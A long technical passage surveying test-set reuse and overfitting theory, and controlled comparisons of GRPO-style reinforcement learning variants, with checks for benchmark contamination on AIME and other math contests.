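If a team decides on all its methods before seeing any scores, reusing a test does limited damage. For m such methods and a test of n randomly drawn problems, a standard result (Hoeffding's inequality, applied to each method in turn) gives

$$P(\text{some score is wrong by more than}\ \varepsilon)\le 2m\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2n}$$

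With 500 problems, this bound guarantees with 95% confidence that all ten scores are within 7.7 points of their true values. The margin grows only to 10.3 points for a thousand methods, because it depends on the logarithm of m, the number of methods. With 30 problems, the margin is already 32 points for ten methods, which is too wide to be useful.

The guarantee fails when earlier scores influence later methods. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows this with an attack on a test of yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept submission is right slightly more often than chance on this particular test, and the vote adds up these small advantages.

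With 500 questions and 500 random submissions, the best single submission would score about 57%, and the combined submission about 71%. On new questions, both would be right half the time. With m submissions and n questions, the inflation from this attack grows with √(m/n), much faster than the √(log m / n) for methods chosen in advance.

Researchers can overfit a training algorithm to a test without intending to. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) points out that ordinary tuning is adaptive, since each score influences what the researcher tries next. Suppose a change to GRPO helps with three of the thirty AIME problems but hurts on similar problems elsewhere. The team keeps it, adds a second change that helps with two others, and continues. Extra sampling and new training seeds would confirm the improvement on those thirty problems,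 but it might not extend to any others. Other teams then start from the published recipe and tune it on the same test.

The attack is harder when questions have many possible answers. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman and Hardt, 2019) proves that with c possible answers the worst inflation is, up to logarithmic factors, at most the larger of √(m/(cn)) and m/n. An AIME answer has a thousand possibilities, so random guessing reveals little. But the second term doesn't shrink as c grows, and with m = 10 methods and n = 30 problems it is one third, so the theory doesn't rule out serious overfitting on such a small test.

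### Limiting what a test reveals

One remedy is to let researchers reuse a test freely but limit what they learn from each use. Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, in which a team can consult the held-out test only through a program that compares a method's average score on the training data with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, the program reports only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the held-out average with random noise added. The number of questions it can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the test, n, provided that the number of times the team's methods overfit grows no faster than n².

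Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where a public leaderboard shows each team's best score so far. It works with error rates, so lower is better:

1. Choose a step size η and set the best published error, $R_0$, to infinity.
2. When submission t arrives, calculate its error on the test, $E_t$.
3. If $E_t<R_{t-1}-\eta$, publish $E_t$ rounded to the nearest multiple of η, and let this be $R_t$.
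4. Otherwise publish the old value again, so that $R_t=R_{t-1}$.

With a step of 2 points, a first submission with an error of 30% gets a published error of 30%. A second with 28.6% also gets 30%, because it hasn't improved by more than 2 points. A third with 27.5% gets 28%. The team never learns whether the second submission was slightly better or worse than the first, so it can't build on that difference.

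This protects the test because the published error can fall only about 1/η times, no matter how many submissions arrive. Most replies repeat the previous one and reveal very little. Blum and Hardt proved that the leaderboard's error is at most on the order of (log(mn)/n)^(1/3), however a team chooses its submissions. They also tried the rule on 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a competition platform. The ranking stayed close to the original, and the small changes near the top were not statistically significant.

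A second version of the Ladder needs no preset step size. It publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the paired difference. With one answer per problem, that threshold is about 8.4 points on AIME for models that score around 30%, so a three-point gain would leave the leaderboard unchanged. Even this threshold is lenient. Blum and Hardt compare it to a significance level of about 15% and describe it as a heuristic.

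Neither method works if researchers can bypass it. AIME's answers are public, so any laboratory can privately calculate exact scores as often as it wants. A team could impose the Ladder on its own evaluation program, but it would still share the test with everyone else. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when one participant holds several accounts, the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Research groups that read each other's papers and tune on the same thirty problems are similar to one participant with several accounts.

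### The ImageNet replication

This theory predicts serious overfitting in image recognition, where researchers had spent almost a decade tuning their models on the same public test sets, including ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. To check for it, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test of 10,000 images in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They took photographs from the same website and a similar period as the originals, and gave the people who labelled them nearly the same instructions.

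Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the ranking barely changed. The table shows some of the models, in percent.

| Model | Original ImageNet test | New test | Rank on original test | Rank on new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

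Later models' leads over earlier ones grew slightly on the new test, whereas they should have shrunk if years of tuning had mostly fitted models to the old images. ResNet-152's advantage over VGG-19 rose from 4.1 points to 5.1, and across all models, each point gained on the old test corresponded to 1.11 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image test that Recht and colleagues also rebuilt, each point gained corresponded to 1.69 points.

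They attribute the drop in accuracy to slightly harder images. When they chose the photographs that the largest share of labellers had assigned to a category, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test. They acknowledge that they could have missed overfitting if tuning had inflated every model's score by about the same amount. But that would not affect a comparison between two methods.

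*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, found the same result beyond image tests. It examined over a hundred Kaggle competitions in which teams repeatedly checked their progress on one set of data, and the organizers decided the final ranking on another set that they used only once. Comparing the two rankings gave little evidence of substantial overfitting.

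### From 10,000 images to thirty problems

These findings are good evidence that worst-case theory is too pessimistic about ordinary research. They don't carry over easily to small gains in RLVR, mainly because the tests are much smaller. At 75% accuracy on 10,000 images, a score has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the best of twenty equally good and independent models would gain about 0.8 points from luck. A single pass through AIME 2024 with DeepSeek's smallest distillation has a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so the best of twenty such passes would gain about 9 points from luck. Averaging each score over 64 passes reduces that gain to 1.1 points, but doesn't reduce the luck in training or in the choice of problems.

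The differences that persisted on ImageNet were also large compared with the noise. Models ranged from about 21% to 83% accuracy on the original test, so their overall order could hardly change much. But the order did change among the top models, which were less than a point apart. PNASNet fell from first to third, and NASNet-A rose from fourth to first. A claimed two-point gain of one GRPO variant over another on AIME is more like the difference between PNASNet and NASNet-A than the difference between ResNet-152 and AlexNet.

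One possible reason for ImageNet's resilience may also apply to RLVR. Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers can't overfit much if all the models they try behave alike, and many of their image models made the same mistakes. Two variants of GRPO that start from the same base model probably also solve most of the same problems, which would limit how much choosing the better test score could inflate the result.

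Another possible reason is that researchers are already following the Ladder without knowing it. Blum and Hardt observed that they do this when they ask only whether a new method is well above the previous best. This is less reassuring for RLVR, where many published gains are smaller than one step of the Ladder would be, and tables of experiments give every variant's score to a tenth of a point.

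Moritz Hardt, who worked on the reusable holdout, the Ladder and the Kaggle study, has since become a prominent defender of benchmarks as well as a critic. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", and the magazine summarizes his view by saying they are broken but fixable. He also wrote a book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), and an essay with the same title, in which he argues that rankings, rather than scores, are the main scientific product of benchmarks. As further evidence he cites ImageNot, a dataset that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as its creators could make it. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet.

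Hardt doesn't expect this stability to carry over automatically to language models. The ImageNet-era models in that experiment all trained on the same images, whereas language models train on huge web collections that nobody outside the developer can inspect. A worse model may therefore rank higher because its training data prepared it better for the test. He proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them. Two algorithms applied to the same base model already share their pretraining, which makes that comparison fairer than one between models from different developers. But the algorithms may not be equally well tuned, since a team that has spent months improving its own may have spent an afternoon on the baseline.

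## Which algorithm changes hold up in controlled comparisons

Researchers have to hold everything else fixed and train many times to find out whether an algorithm is better, or just better tuned or luckier. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this on an unusual scale in *DataFlex-RL*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with 13 configurations of one GRPO recipe, using the same 12 seeds for each, and scored all 156 models on 12 benchmarks.

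The configurations differ in their data policy, which determines what the model learns from in each update. Four discard some rollouts, four give some rollouts or tokens extra weight, and three change the proportions of mathematics, logic and science problems during training. The other two are controls that treat all rollouts alike and draw equally on the three subjects. Every run used the same 15,000 training problems, five rollouts per problem and 300 steps.

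### Eight methods and no clear winner

Ordinary GRPO raised the overall score, which weights the three subjects equally, from 42.01% to 49.77%. That is a training gain of 7.76 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.28 to 8.25. The algorithmic gains of the eight methods that discard or reweight rollouts were much smaller:

| Method | What it does | Difference from ordinary GRPO | 95% interval |
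|---|---|---|---|
| difffilter | Keeps only groups with two or three correct answers out of five | +0.08 | −0.67 to 0.82 |
| diffband | Doubles the weight of answers with middling rewards | −0.02 | −0.61 to 0.57 |
| softmax | Gives large advantages exponentially more weight | −0.23 | −1.44 to 0.98 |
| ar | Gives improbable tokens less weight | −0.28 | −1.15 to 0.60 |
| topk | Keeps the half of the batch with the largest advantages | −0.38 | −1.14 to 0.38 |
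| maxvar | Keeps about half of each group, chosen for contrasting rewards | −0.58 | −1.39 to 0.23 |
| per | Gives large advantages moderately more weight | −0.86 | −3.28 to 1.57 |
| gfpo | Keeps the three answers with the most reward per token | −0.90 | −1.87 to 0.08 |

Every interval includes zero. The nine averages, including ordinary GRPO's, span 0.97 points, about an eighth of the training gain. The three methods that shift the mix of subjects score 0.16 to 0.61 points above their own control, but those intervals also include zero. Topk ranked first on the first three seeds but fell below ordinary GRPO when all twelve were counted.

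Seven of the eight differences are negative, but this may not mean that the methods do harm, because all eight share one control and a lucky result for that control would lower them all. The control for the subject-mixing methods, described as the same procedure as ordinary GRPO, averaged 49.00%, which is 0.77 points below the shared control. Six of the eight methods scored above 49.00%. Judging by the two intervals, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the controls only about 2% of the time, so something else may have differed between the two sets of runs. Liang and colleagues are therefore right to compare each method only with the control from its own set.

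They also warn that their results do not establish that the methods are equal. An interval that includes zero means only that the experiment did not show which method was better. For difffilter, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 0.8. The difference is much less certain for per, whose runs had a standard deviation of about 4 points, compared with less than 1 for ordinary GRPO. At least one of the runs with per probably went badly. Longer training or other settings might also produce gains that did not appear in 300 steps. Still, none of the intervals extends above 1.6 points, so a true gain of three points in this setup would be surprising for any of the eight methods.

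A repetition with Llama-3.1-8B didn't produce a consistent winner either. GRPO raised its score from 10.87% to 21.12%, and the other methods averaged between 18.66% and 21.98%. The lowest score belonged to softmax, which had been unremarkable on Qwen. (An earlier version of these Llama scores was wrong because the evaluation program had silently given zero on math tests it didn't support.)

In another experiment, Liang and colleagues tested whether it matters which rollouts a method keeps. Using the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, they replaced each of three selection rules with a random choice of the same number of rollouts or groups. Random choice scored 0.5 points higher than difffilter, 0.6 lower than topk and 2.5 lower than maxvar. Even the 2.5-point gap is weak evidence that maxvar's rule helps, because each version was run three times and the scores of its random version had a standard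 deviation of 3.2 points.

### Different benchmarks, different winners

The choice of tests affected the ranking more than most of the methods affected the score. Liang and colleagues ranked nine configurations of the instruction-tuned model, with three seeds each, in two ways. One ranking used the balanced average of all 12 benchmarks. The other used an average of five mathematics tests and GPQA, with no logic tests, which resembles the selection in many RLVR papers. gfpo and difffilter ranked highest on the balanced average, while topk and diffband ranked highest on the math-heavy average.

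The rank correlation between the math-heavy and balanced rankings was −0.33, where 1 means identical rankings, 0 unrelated ones and −1 exactly reversed ones. With only nine configurations, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.7 to be statistically significant, so this is not good evidence that methods that help with mathematics do harm elsewhere. But the math-heavy ranking did not predict the balanced one.

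Liang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the missing logic tests, because other ways of averaging all 12 benchmarks correlated at 0.88 with the balanced ranking. Some of that agreement is automatic, since those averages combine the same 12 scores. Noise probably contributes to the disagreement too, because the nine math-heavy averages span only 0.90 points, and random variation can easily reorder methods that close together. But some trade-offs also looked real. For example, diffband had the highest average in logic, 59.0%, and the lowest in science, 44.2%.

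### Why variants of GRPO can land close together

Changes to GRPO's formula can be smaller than they look. Bay and Yearick show this with an identity that holds for right-or-wrong rewards. Take the earlier example of eight answers, two of them correct, with GRPO advantages of 1.73 and −0.58. Let $\bar s_+$ be the average direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make a correct answer more likely, and $\bar s_-$ the same for a wrong answer. The update from this group is then

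$$g=\frac{2(1.73)\,\bar s_+-6(0.58)\,\bar s_-}{8}\approx 0.433\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

The 0.433 is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the same number that GRPO divided by to calculate the advantages. This is true for any group that contains both right and wrong answers. With k correct out of eight, the update is

$$g=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(8-k)}}{8}$$

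Dr. GRPO omits the division by σ, so its update is $\sigma^2(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$. This update points in the same direction as GRPO's and differs only in length.

| Correct answers out of eight | GRPO (σ) | Dr. GRPO (σ²) | GRPO's update relative to Dr. GRPO's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 or 7 | 0.331 | 0.109 | 3.0 times |
| 2 or 6 | 0.433 | 0.188 | 2.3 times |
| 3 or 5 | 0.484 | 0.234 | 2.1 times |
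| 4 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 2.0 times |

Doubling Dr. GRPO's learning rate would make the two updates equal for an evenly split group. The updates would then differ most for groups with one or seven correct answers, where Dr. GRPO's would be about a third smaller. DAPO replaces all-correct and all-wrong groups, which changes only the top row of the table.

In a simulation with groups of eight, Bay and Yearick found that problems with solve rates below 10% or above 90% received 17.0% of the training signal under GRPO and 14.3% under Dr. GRPO. A shift this small could easily leave final scores within a point or two of each other, but it could also matter over thousands of steps. In the same simulation, the hardest quarter of the problems reached an average solve rate of 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. However, the simulation used 6,000 problems that each had one adjustable number, with no language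 model. Dr. GRPO's updates are also at most half as large as GRPO's, so part of its lag may be due to slower learning.

The identity describes only the first update on a fresh batch, before clipping has any effect, and it doesn't account for how each algorithm averages over answers of different lengths. It explains why one difference between the algorithms may be unimportant, but it doesn't prove that complete training runs will end at the same score.

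*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) compares three ways of scaling advantages when training an 8-billion-parameter model: dividing them by the group's standard deviation, dividing them by the whole batch's standard deviation, and not dividing them. All three performed similarly.

*Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares complete algorithms and reports no statistically significant difference between GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO. The models were R1-Distill-1.5B trained with LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters. GRPO averaged 40.5%, Dr. GRPO 42.0% and DAPO 42.5%. The untrained model also averaged 40.5%, which weakens the evidence that the algorithms perform alike, because they can hardly differ much when training achieves so little. On one test, AIME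 2025 with 32 answers per problem, GRPO scored 15.8% and Dr. GRPO 25.4%. That gap is far too large to be sampling noise, though random variation between training runs could explain it.

Another apparent exception also fits the identity. In three-seed experiments by Jia and colleagues, GRPO scored 75.6% on MATH-500 and Dr. GRPO scored 70.5%, and GRPO led by 8.9 points on Minerva Math. The missing division can't be the main cause, because one version of GAPO, Jia and colleagues' own method, also leaves it out and scored 75.7% on MATH-500 and slightly higher than GRPO on Minerva Math. Some other part of the Dr. GRPO setup must have lowered its scores.

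### The same change can help one model and hurt another

Average results can also hide that a change helps in some conditions and hurts in others. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested popular training tricks in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* by changing one technique at a time in a common software framework. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each in a base version and an "aligned" version that had already had further training. The training sets contained 5,000 easy, medium or hard math problems.

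| Change | Where it helped | Where it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the upper clipping limit above 0.2 | Aligned models | Base models, where it did little or lowered accuracy |
| Weighting every token equally, instead of every answer | Base models | Aligned models, which usually did better with answers weighted equally |
| Not dividing by the batch's standard deviation | Easy training problems | Hard ones, where it made little difference |
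| Ignoring answers that exceed the length limit | A limit of 8,000 tokens | A limit of 20,000 tokens |

In the base models, clipping affected only about 0.3% of tokens, so loosening it had little effect. In the aligned models, the lower limit often clipped words such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which can begin a new line of reasoning. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation is risky on easy problems because nearly every answer is correct. If 99% are correct, the standard deviation is about 0.1, and dividing by it makes the updates about ten times larger.

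This would explain why papers recommend opposite settings, each with a gain to support it. But the evidence for any single entry in the table is limited. The bands around the accuracy curves show how much one training run fluctuates, not how much separate runs differ. The aligned models also gained only about two points from training, which leaves little room for one technique to beat another. The paper also suggests a "scaling law" between the clipping limit and performance, but the evidence is a few limits tried on one small model. The 4-billion-parameter model did best at 0.32, the highest value tested, while the larger model did best at 0.28.

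Liu, Liu and colleagues then combined two changes. They subtracted the group's average reward but divided by the batch's standard deviation, and they weighted all tokens equally. With the ordinary PPO loss and no critic, this combination outperformed both GRPO and the more elaborate DAPO in their experiments.

### A plain recipe trained for longer

He, Qu and colleagues (2025) took simplification further in *JustRL*. Other teams had been improving R1-Distill-1.5B by training it in up to nine stages, changing length limits and penalties for long answers. He, Qu and colleagues trained it with GRPO for 4,380 steps, using one set of fixed settings throughout. They then applied the same settings to a stronger model, OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B.

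| Starting model | Untrained | More elaborate recipe | JustRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 37.7 | 53.1 (ProRL-V2) | 54.9 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 56.7 | 63.8 (QuestA) | 64.3 |

These are average percentages over nine mathematics tests. JustRL's leads of 1.8 and 0.5 points are small enough to be training luck, and the models also had different training data. The comparison does support the claim that the extra machinery wasn't necessary to reach these scores. The team estimates that JustRL used about half as many training tokens as ProRL-V2, assuming ProRL-V2 discarded half of its rollouts. If it discarded none, the two used about the same number.

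Training length plausibly explains much of the difference between published recipes. DeepScaleR started from the same R1 distillation as JustRL but averaged 44.9% on these tests, ten points lower. It had trained on about 1.8 million answers, and JustRL on about 9 million. A table listing only the names and scores would make the gap look like a difference between algorithms.

JustRL differs from the original GRPO, though, because it uses DAPO's raised clipping limit, which He, Qu and colleagues count as part of the baseline. Successful changes eventually stop being counted as innovations because everyone uses them. They also found that adding two other common tricks, a penalty for long answers and a more forgiving answer checker, could make the results worse by reducing the variety of solutions the model tried. A change that helps a weak recipe may therefore be useless or harmful in a good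 one.

### Separating the final level from the speed

A comparison at a single training budget can't distinguish an algorithm that learns faster from one that ends up better. Khatri and colleagues addressed this by fitting a curve to each run. They measured R, the average pass rate on 1,000 problems held out from the training collection, after every 100 steps, and modeled how it depends on the computing time C:

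$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting score and $A$ is the score that the model approaches with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ determines how steeply the curve rises. The model learns faster when $C_{\text{mid}}$ is lower and ends up better when $A$ is higher.

As a made-up example, suppose both methods start at 30% and have B = 2. The fast method has a final level of 54% and reaches its midpoint after 2,000 hours of processor time. The slow method has a final level of 60% and reaches its midpoint after 4,000 hours.

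| Processor hours | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 42.0 | 36.0 |
| 4,000 | 49.2 | 45.0 |
| 8,000 | 52.6 | 54.0 |
| 16,000 | 53.6 | 58.2 |

The fast method leads by 6 points at 2,000 hours but trails by almost 5 at 16,000, so a paper could accurately report either result.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 processor hours to test such differences. Three runs of the same recipe reached final levels within 1.5 points of their average, so the researchers treat gaps of less than 2 points as noise. Some changes had much larger effects, the largest coming from numerical precision. One program generates the answers and another trains the model, and small rounding differences between them distort the probability ratio ρ. Calculating the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs raised the fitted final level from 52% to 61%. Replacing DAPO's loss with the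 GSPO or CISPO loss also raised it substantially. CISPO caps the ratio but keeps updating the token, whereas DAPO's clipping can stop the update.

They then combined the best choices in a recipe called ScaleRL and tested each component by removing it, using 16,000 hours per run. This time nearly all the final levels were within 2 points of each other. Even going back to DAPO's loss or to lower precision barely changed the 8-billion-parameter model's final level. The same change can therefore be worth nine points in one recipe and almost nothing in another, which is a good reason not to add up gains from separate papers.

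The remaining difference was mostly in speed. With the final levels set equal, the fitted B was 2.01 for CISPO and 1.77 for DAPO's loss. If both reached their midpoints at the same time, DAPO would need about 16% more compute than CISPO to get to 90% of the total gain. That saving is useful in a large run, but saying that CISPO produces a smarter model would be misleading.

The method's main limitation is that the final level is an extrapolation. It worked well for ScaleRL, where a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of a run closely predicted its score at 100,000. It is less reliable for shorter experiments because, as Cheng, Huang and colleagues point out, the flattening typically appears only late in training, beyond the budgets of most research groups. In their runs, a formula with no ceiling, in which the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, fitted about as well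 as the S-shaped curve. When both fit, the data provide little evidence about the final level. Both formulas predicted mathematics scores reliably up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but were less reliable for programming and planning.

A higher score on held-out training problems also doesn't guarantee better results elsewhere. Khatri and colleagues found that with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the held-out score kept rising. Larger batches avoided this, but they performed worse at first and overtook the small ones only later, so a short trial would have led to the wrong choice of batch size.

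### Changes that prevent collapse or matter only at scale

Some algorithm changes are valuable because they keep training stable for longer. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 processor hours, when more than a tenth of the answers were reaching the length limit. Adjusting DAPO's clipping limit extended stable training to about 5,000 hours, the precision fix extended it to about 6,000, and CISPO to about 7,000. The combined recipe ran for 100,000 hours. A comparison that ended at 3,000 hours would have missed this gain in stability and might have shown no difference between any of these changes.

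Other changes may matter mainly for certain kinds of model. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, called experts. After an update, the same token may go through different experts, so its probability can jump even if the model has changed little. GRPO uses a separate probability ratio for each token, so these jumps affect it directly. GSPO uses the geometric average of the ratios over the whole answer. If one token in a 1,000-token answer doubles in probability and the rest stay the same, GSPO's ratio is $2^{1/1000}$, or about 1.0007. This is a good argument for using GSPO on mixture-of-experts models, but an experiment on a dense model, in which every token uses the whole network, wouldn't test it.

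Whether an algorithm change helps can depend on the type of model. In ScaleRL, the precision fix made little difference to the dense 8-billion-parameter model but improved training of Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 experts. A team that tested only the dense model could reasonably have removed the fix as unnecessary.

Efficiency gains can also be real when accuracy doesn't change. Khatri and colleagues saved considerable compute by letting the model keep generating answers while the training program updated it, instead of making generation and updating wait for each other. In *DataFlex-RL*, gfpo and ordinary GRPO had almost identical accuracy on five mathematics tests with the instruction-tuned model (72.21% and 72.19%), but gfpo's answers were about 5% shorter, a modest benefit that a table of accuracies would not show.

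### Small gains that repeat across seeds

Jia and colleagues' GAPO is one of the better-supported claims of a small improvement in accuracy. It changes only the upper clipping limit, which becomes looser when correct answers are rare. For a group of eight with k correct answers, the token-level version uses

$$\varepsilon_{\text{high}}(k)=0.20+0.08\cdot\frac{8-k}{7}$$

A correct answer gets a limit of 0.28 if it is the only correct one in its group of eight, about 0.25 if four are correct, and 0.20 if all eight are. The main version applies the same idea to GSPO, with much smaller limits.

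Over three seeds, that version of GAPO beat GSPO with a raised but fixed limit on five of six mathematics tests, though not all of the gains were significant. The average gain across all six, including a loss on AMC, was about half a point. The 1.7-point gain on AIME 2024 could have come from a few problems that happened to suit the method, but GAPO also gained 1.0 point on AIME 2025, with a p-value below 0.01. This gain on a second set of hard problems makes Jia and colleagues' explanation more plausible, which is that the method helps where correct answers are scarce.

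Poor baseline tuning isn't an obvious explanation either. When Jia and colleagues tried four upper limits for ordinary GSPO, its AIME 2024 scores ranged from 15.3% to 16.2%. GAPO's worst setting beat all of these, with scores ranging from 17.4% to 18.2% across its settings. They also split a GSPO run into two branches at step 600, when clipping had begun to affect many tokens. The branch that switched to GAPO kept a higher Pass@256 than the one that continued with GSPO. Because both branches started from the same model, this is good evidence that the clipping rule itself makes a difference.

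The repeated runs cover only one model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. On Llama-3.2-3B, each method was run once, and GAPO led by 0.2 points on AIME 2024.

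## How to check whether a gain is real

Testing on new problems is a good first check for most claims, because it can expose memorized answers and settings tuned to an old test. For example, a second set of hard problems made GAPO's small gain more believable. If the team has released its trained models, the check takes only the computing time to generate some answers.

### The gain on an old test and on a new one

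A model's score often falls on a new test, but that may be because the new test is harder. Comparing the trained model's gain over its starting model on the old problems with its gain on the new ones is more informative. The table shows both gains, calculated from scores that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured. The ± figures are standard errors from sampling, with ten passes per model.

| Model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Starting model's score on AIME 2025 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
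|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR | +10.0 ± 1.6 | 8.7 | −0.9 ± 1.6 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | +7.3 ± 1.6 | 8.7 | +0.1 ± 1.5 |
| FastCuRL | +7.6 ± 2.0 | 22.3 | +4.7 ± 2.0 |
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 ± 2.6 | 22.3 | +8.0 ± 2.1 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | +16.4 ± 1.4 | 0.0 | +15.7 ± 0.9 |
| OpenThinker | +18.2 ± 2.2 | 7.3 | +18.7 ± 1.8 |

OpenThinker learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions, while the other five models were trained with reinforcement learning. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is more prone to overfitting than supervised training. Open Reasoner Zero doesn't fit that conclusion, because it kept nearly all of a 16-point gain. The two models whose gains vanished both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which could complete a fifth of the 2024 problems from memory, so the base model is at least as plausible an explanation as the training method.

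A very low starting score can also shrink a gain. LIMR's starting model solves fewer than three of the thirty problems from 2025, and the rest may be too hard for a modest improvement to show. One rough correction is to assume that training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on both tests. On AIME 2024 the factor was

$$\frac{0.307/0.693}{0.207/0.793}\approx 1.70$$

Multiplying the odds at a score of 8.7% by 1.70 gives a score of 13.9%, a gain of 5.2 points. The harder test therefore explains a little under half of the shortfall, and LIMR was still 6 points below the corrected expectation. A low starting score doesn't rule out a large gain, since Open Reasoner Zero and OpenThinker both made large gains from lower starting scores.

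Thirty problems is also a small sample, however many times each model attempts them. Suppose LIMR's true gain varies from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 25 points. The difference between its gains on two sets of thirty would have a standard error of 6.8 points, so the observed difference of 10.9 points would be only 1.6 standard errors. Oat-Zero shows the same pattern, but on the same sixty problems, so it adds little independent evidence. Even DeepScaleR looks less consistent in another of Hochlehnert and colleagues' comparisons, where its gains are 9.0 and 4.4 points. Several new contests are needed to confirm a suspicion raised by one pair.

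### Newly held contests

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics contests within hours or days of each one, before developers could have trained on the problems. The contests recur every year, so they keep supplying new problems. Each model answers every problem four times with its developer's recommended settings. Testing more than 50 models on 162 problems cost about $2,000.

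One check uses students' results to correct for differences in difficulty between contests. If the score that put a student in the top 1% was higher in 2024 than in 2025, a model's score should also be higher in 2024. On AIME 2024, many models scored 10 to 20 points above the level that students' results predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B about 40 points above it. Scores on HMMT, a less prominent contest run by Harvard and MIT students, fitted the prediction much better. The method assumes that whatever makes a contest harder for students makes it harder for models by the same amount. It also estimates how inflated a score is, not how inflated one algorithm's gain over another is, since two algorithms that start from the same contaminated model would both score too high.

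A new contest can include problems that are already online in a similar form. Balunovic and colleagues found this for eight of the thirty AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT problem. Most were easier problems, and the team doesn't think they affected the overall results. But a gain of two or three points on AIME amounts to less than one problem, so a researcher checking such a gain should recalculate it without those eight.

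The contests are also too small to distinguish models with similar scores. GPT-5 averages 91.3% across four contests, with a margin of ±2.4 points if all 520 answers, four to each of 130 problems, are treated as independent. If a model's four answers to a problem always agreed, the margin for a new set of problems would be twice as wide. The models are ranked with a paired permutation test, which repeatedly swaps two models' results on randomly chosen problems and counts how often the difference in scores is at least as large as the real one. This is also a good test for comparing two algorithms.

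AIME and HMMT are now too easy for the strongest models. Dekoninck and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 reached 97% on both, but they still recommend these contests for evaluating smaller models and new methods, which covers most RLVR experiments. Each monthly edition of their research-level questions takes about $100 in model calls and a day of human review. Models score about the same on editions from before and after their own release, so leaked questions probably don't inflate the scores much.

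They once collected contest problems that the best models had failed to solve. At a late stage they had 24, and closer checking eliminated half as faulty. Building a harder test from only unsolved problems therefore selects for mistakes in the test. Keeping only the problems that a team's baseline fails also handicaps the baseline, because the problems weren't selected for any other model's failures.

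A paper can easily include a test on contests newer than its model. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proposes a method for training without correct answers and tests it with Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2026 and two editions of HMMT, all released after that model. The method's average accuracy was lower than that of ordinary training with correct rewards, but higher than that of the other methods that don't use the answers.

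### Changing the numbers in old problems

Researchers can also make an old problem new by changing its numbers. *VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) does this for AMC, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. One problem asks for the area of the region where ||x| − 1| + ||y| − 1| ≤ 1. *VAR-MATH* replaces each 1 with a variable a, so the answer changes from 8 to 8a². A model that has memorized the 8 will fail when a is 2 and the answer is 32.

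Each problem has up to five versions. The loose score is the average accuracy over all of them. The strict score gives credit only if the model solves every version. The table shows some results for AIME 2024.

| Model | Original problems | Altered, loose score | Altered, strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (untrained) | 10.8 | 7.9 | 3.2 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 34.0 | 22.3 | 12.8 |
| Light-R1-7B-DS | 40.8 | 40.6 | 23.8 |
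| Qwen2.5-32B (untrained) | 8.8 | 7.9 | 2.3 |
| SRPO-Qwen-32B | 55.6 | 46.9 | 29.2 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 51.7 | 50.9 | 29.8 |

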